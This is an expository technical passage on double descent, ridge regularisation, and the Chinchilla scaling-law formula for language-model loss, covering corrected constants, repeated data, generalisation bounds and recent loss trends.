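Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights. In the first linear model, the best λ is σ²g/r², which gives excess risks of 0.74, 1.77, 3.11 and 4.59 at 50, 99, 200 and 1,000 features. The peak of 99 disappears, and the excess risk rises steadily with the number of features. The best λ depends on r² and σ², which are unknown in practice, but Hastie and colleagues proved that choosing λ by cross-validation (repeatedly testing on held-out examples) does equally well for large samples.

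The peak therefore comes from fitting noisy data with too little regularisation, and it can be avoided even when p is close to n. When extra features lower the approximation error, tuned ridge can even have its lowest risk near p = n, where the unpenalised fit does worst. An arbitrary penalty is not always enough, however, since Nakkiran and colleagues still found double descent in a convolutional network trained with weight decay on noisy labels.

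In the hidden-variable model, the best penalty at large p is close to zero, even with noisy labels. The noise in the many features already acts as a penalty, as the weak directions did in the benign example. This may partly explain why explicit regularisation often makes only a modest difference in large networks.

### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth and colleagues (2023) dispute that these curves contradict classical theory. They argue that some of the curves plot two kinds of complexity on one axis, and that the second descent begins where the axis switches from one kind to the other.

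The clearest case is the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in each tree until the trees fitted the data, and then increased the number of trees. They describe this combined axis as a hybrid. Larger trees make the predictor more flexible, but averaging more trees makes it smoother. On separate axes, increasing tree size would produce an ordinary curve and averaging more trees would produce a steady improvement. The peak on the combined axis would be wherever the experimenter switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

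Linear regression has a subtler version of the same switch. Up to p = n, each new feature gives the fit another direction to use. Beyond n, the fit always uses n directions, and new features only change which ones. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so we can measure this change with the effective number of parameters, which is n times the average sum of squared weights. For the four models in the first table, it is 50, 99, 100 and 100 at the training inputs. At new inputs, which are the ones that matter for generalisation, it is 100, 9,900, 100 and 11, so by this measure the model with 1,000 features is the simplest of the four there.

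*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the comparison to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and also finds that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions for new inputs.

The argument is convincing about forests and about the danger of equating complexity with a parameter count, but it explains less than it may seem to. In linear regression, the effective number of parameters at new inputs is just the noise variance of the predictions multiplied by n/σ², so it has to peak where that variance peaks. One can calculate it only after fitting the model, so it can't be used to decide in advance how large a network to train. The ResNet experiments also changed only the width, so they didn't switch axes as the forest experiment did.

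### When greater expressiveness helps or hurts

The conditions below are theorems for linear models under the assumptions given above. For trained networks they are expectations that the experiments broadly support.

A more expressive model tends to predict better when:

- the smaller model leaves out a substantial part of the true relationship, and the additions capture some of it;
- many features each carry a little information, and nobody knows which to select;
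- the model is well past the size at which it can just fit the data, and training favours solutions with small weights;
- the signal lies in a few strong directions, and many more weak directions than examples are available to absorb the noise;
- the penalty or stopping time is tuned on held-out data.

It tends to predict worse when:

- the smaller model already contains the true relationship, so that the additions only spread the signal or fit noise;
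- the larger model can only just fit noisy training data, with little or no regularisation;
- someone already knows which few features matter;
- the weak directions are too few, have too much total variance, or contain the signal itself;
- training starts from large weights or otherwise ends at a large-norm solution, so that the fit to noise spills over into new predictions.

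## How model size and data size divide the loss of language models

Many of the networks in double-descent experiments fit their training data exactly, some after thousands of passes through it. Large language models have usually had so much text available that training goes through most of it only once, and the model never comes close to fitting it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied this setting with over 400 transformers, which had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the final losses in one formula:

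L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p over the predicted tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants fitted to the results. This β is unrelated to the smoothness β in the approximation theorems.

### Matching the terms to the three errors

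Hoffmann and colleagues derived the formula from a split of the risk. In the notation used earlier, f₀ is the best possible predictor, f₁ the best transformer with N parameters, f₂ the one with the lowest training loss, and f₃ the one that training returns. The terms correspond to them as follows:

- **E** is the Bayes error R(f₀). It is above zero because no predictor can always know the next word.
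- **A/N^α** is the approximation error R(f₁) − R(f₀).
- **B/D^β** is everything else, R(f₃) − R(f₁), which combines the estimation error and the optimisation error.

Hoffmann and colleagues combine estimation and optimisation error because training makes a single pass through the data and ends before reaching f₂. In a single pass, each batch of text is new to the model, so the loss on that batch is an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text. They could therefore fit the formula to smoothed training losses.

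### The three terms for one model

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fitted the experiments badly. They recovered 240 of the runs by reading the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts. The original fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The paper had also rounded the exponents too coarsely. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens. The corrected fit is

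L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies it to Gopher and Chinchilla, which took similar amounts of computation to train. Gopher is the earlier model, and Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test their advice.

| | Parameters N | Tokens D | Model-size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
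| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Chinchilla, N doubled | 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0640 | 0.0752 | 1.9564 |
| Chinchilla, D doubled | 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0583 | 1.9570 |

A loss of 1.97 is equivalent to always choosing between about 7.2 equally likely tokens. Under this fit, most of that loss is irreducible. Doubling the model size N removes 21% of the model-size term, and doubling the data size D removes 22% of the data term, whatever the starting sizes. Halving the data term takes about 6.7 times as much text.

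Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation a larger model must be trained on less text. The loss is then lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Both terms are 0.028 for Chinchilla, but for Gopher they are 0.018 and 0.048, so Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied text collection.

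The total loss is known much more precisely than its split into three terms. For Chinchilla, the original constants (unrounded) give 1.693 for E, 0.085 for the model term and 0.142 for the data term. Their sum is within 3% of the sum from the corrected constants, but the data term is nearly twice the corrected one. The corrected E has a standard error of 0.03, which is more than a third of either the corrected model term or the corrected data term. The split matters in practice because the original constants imply that a model like Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

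### A data term that does not grow with the model

In the example of averaging within bins, the estimation error was 0.2k/n, so doubling the number of bins doubled it. VC bounds on networks also grow with the number of parameters. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, however, doubling N does not change the data term, so for any fixed D a larger model always has a lower predicted loss.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" contains U-shaped curves of loss against model size, but each curve holds computation fixed rather than data. The largest models on a curve did worse because they were trained on the least text. Classical theory predicts a U-shaped curve when the amount of data is fixed, but in the paper's formula, loss then always falls as model size grows.

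Chinchilla has 20 training tokens per parameter, so it isn't overparameterised if each token counts as an example. A VC bound would be no use here all the same. The natural logarithm of 70 billion is about 25, which makes √(WL log W/D) equal to √(1.25L), and this is above 1 at any depth L. (Even that calculation is generous, since tokens in the same document are far from independent.)

Hoffmann and colleagues assumed, before fitting the formula, that the data term does not depend on N. They did so because stochastic gradient descent should converge at a rate that depends only on how smooth the loss is, not on the number of parameters. The usual guarantees of this kind apply to convex losses, but a transformer's loss is not convex in its weights. Known theory also suggests exponents of about ½ for both terms, well above the fitted ones.

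This assumption also cannot be tested with models near the recommended size. If every model in a family has 20 tokens per parameter, an error proportional to N/D is the same for all of them, and the fit adds it to E. Only runs with other ratios can reveal it. Most of Besiroglu and colleagues' 240 runs fitted the formula closely, which is decent evidence that any such error is small over the range tested. But they had left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar computation. Classical theory would expect large models to do worst at such low ratios, but it is not clear that the ratio caused the high losses. Each of these runs saw less than about a billion tokens, so too few training steps could also explain them.

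More recent fits give some support to an interaction between N and D. *Skaling* (2026) compares the additive formula with one that couples the two. On one large collection of runs, the additive formula had an error of 1.48 when extrapolated to larger models, compared with 0.47 for the coupled formula, and 1.98 when extrapolated to more data, compared with 0.88. The advantage nearly vanished for the most distant extrapolations in that collection, where the errors were 2.46 and 2.32. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the advice on how to divide computation between model size and data holds under various changes to the analysis. However, that advice can be good even if the terms in the formula don't measure what their labels suggest.

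The labels are also loose because the data term includes optimisation error, which depends on the training schedule. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had advised using ten times the computation to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of one learning-rate schedule for all runs, which made training on less text look worse than it needed to be. The constants also change with the training task. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to models that generate text by diffusion instead of one token at a time. The exponents were similar, but the best allocation used 2.2 to 6.7 times more data, with correspondingly smaller models.

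### When the text runs out

Hoffmann and colleagues used no token more than once. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues extended the formula to models that train on the same text several times. As *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) describes it, their version keeps the three terms but replaces N and D with adjusted values that depend on the amount of unique text. A repeated token lowers the loss less than a new one does, but in this formula it never raises the loss.

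Repeating training data can do harm in practice. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computation. With ordinary settings, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell with the first repetitions and then rose. Larger models also helped only up to a point. Even with the number of passes tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen such overfitting but left most of those runs out of their fit.

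When data is scarce, language models show the classical rise in loss as they grow. The rise disappeared when Kim and colleagues tuned the weight decay. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best values ranged from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest. The loss then fell with every increase in size, up to seven parameters per token, which is 140 times the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. Tuned ridge regression similarly removed the peak in the linear models.

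The remaining gains from size were small, however. With N in billions, the losses followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

so a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within about 0.04 of the limit for an infinitely large one. Averaging several models did better. Kim and colleagues trained copies that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and averaged the scores they gave to each possible next token.

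| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings, best size | 3.75 | Trained models |
| Tuned weight decay | 3.43 | Limit of infinite size |
| Average of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | Limit of infinitely many models |
| The same, with settings retuned for averaging | 3.27 | Limit of infinitely many models |
| Average of larger and larger models | 3.17 | Both limits |

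Averaging scores in this way is the same as taking the rescaled geometric mean of the probabilities, the average that the bias-variance decomposition requires for cross-entropy. The difference in loss between one model and an infinite average of its copies is therefore the variance due to the random seed. A single tuned model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57, which puts this variance at about 0.23. The best settings for averaging had more passes and less weight decay, which makes sense because each model then overfits more, but averaging removes much of the extra variance. Kim and colleagues suggest a different but compatible explanation, that each copy learns only some of the useful features in the data and the average can use them all.

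Kim and colleagues also had eight averaged models generate text, then trained a new model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36, which shows that a network of that size can reach that loss. At least 0.21 of the single model's 3.57 therefore came from estimation and optimisation, not from the class being too small. Yet in the fitted curve, the 0.14 between 3.57 and 3.43 belongs to the model-size term, because it shrinks as N grows. In this setting, at least, the model-size term is not the approximation error.

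The limits in the table are extrapolations, and the curve for single models has three constants fitted to only four sizes. But the improvement doesn't depend on these limits. Kim and colleagues estimate that ordinary training would need 3.75 times as much text to match five averaged models that they actually trained, each with 1.4 billion parameters. With both limits, their estimate rises to 5.17 times. They found similar gains at up to 1.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Chinchilla was trained on, and their fitted curves predict that the gains would persist with more tokens.

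### Whether the generalisation gap shrinks with scale

A model that sees each token once has little opportunity to overfit, and its generalisation gap is usually very small. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tried to prove in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that the gap should stay small as models grow. They applied compression bounds to the Pythia models, which have public training data and copies saved throughout training, and chose the copies trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

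Their main bound uses four bits per weight, and Qiu and colleagues later improved on it. Because the number of tokens per weight is fixed, the two parts of the bound that depend only on the description length stay at about 2.0, roughly equal to the training loss, however large the model is.

The other two parts of the bound shrink with scale, so the bound improves even though its largest parts do not shrink. One of the two shrinking parts measures how much the loss varies from token to token. In the published fit, it falls from about 0.25 at 100 million parameters to 0.11 at 10 billion. The other is the loss added by rounding the weights.

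A second version does not use the parameter count. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each token using the current model, and both then train their models on that token, so they end with the same network. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses on each token just before the models train on it. Subtracting the length of the same text when encoded with the finished model gives an estimate of how much information the model has absorbed.

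If the loss during training follows Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the information per token is β/(1−β) times the data term, or a little over half of it with the corrected constants. It therefore falls as D^(−β), even though N grows in proportion to D. In the Pythia models, the total information grew roughly as the square root of N. At the sizes tested, bounds based on this estimate of description length were looser than bounds based on storing the weights in four bits. If the trend continues, the two estimates should cross at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

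The fall in the bound depends on the shape of the loss curve, and it does not show that the generalisation gap itself falls. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not explain why the curve has that shape. Their guarantee also concerns new next tokens after contexts from the training text, so it is weaker than a guarantee for new documents.

### What faster progress in 2026 means for a fixed formula

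If the formula stays fixed, steady growth in computation reduces the loss by less each year. If N and D both doubled every year starting from Chinchilla, the corrected fit predicts that the loss would fall by 0.034 in the first year, 0.027 in the second and 0.021 in the third.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the set of code is small and that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the earlier figures.

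These figures do not refute the formula. The chart plots loss against date, though Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would have preferred to see it plotted against computation. Without N and D, nobody outside the company can tell whether the models suddenly grew, the constants changed, or both. A forum comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research and a backlog of computing power at about the same time.

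The constants can change. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better text improved benchmark scores as much as a 12-fold increase in computation would have, and better model designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Such improvements alter A, B and perhaps the exponents, and E depends on the text used for testing. Constants fitted to models from 2022 are therefore a poor basis for predicting the loss of a model trained with 2026 methods and data.
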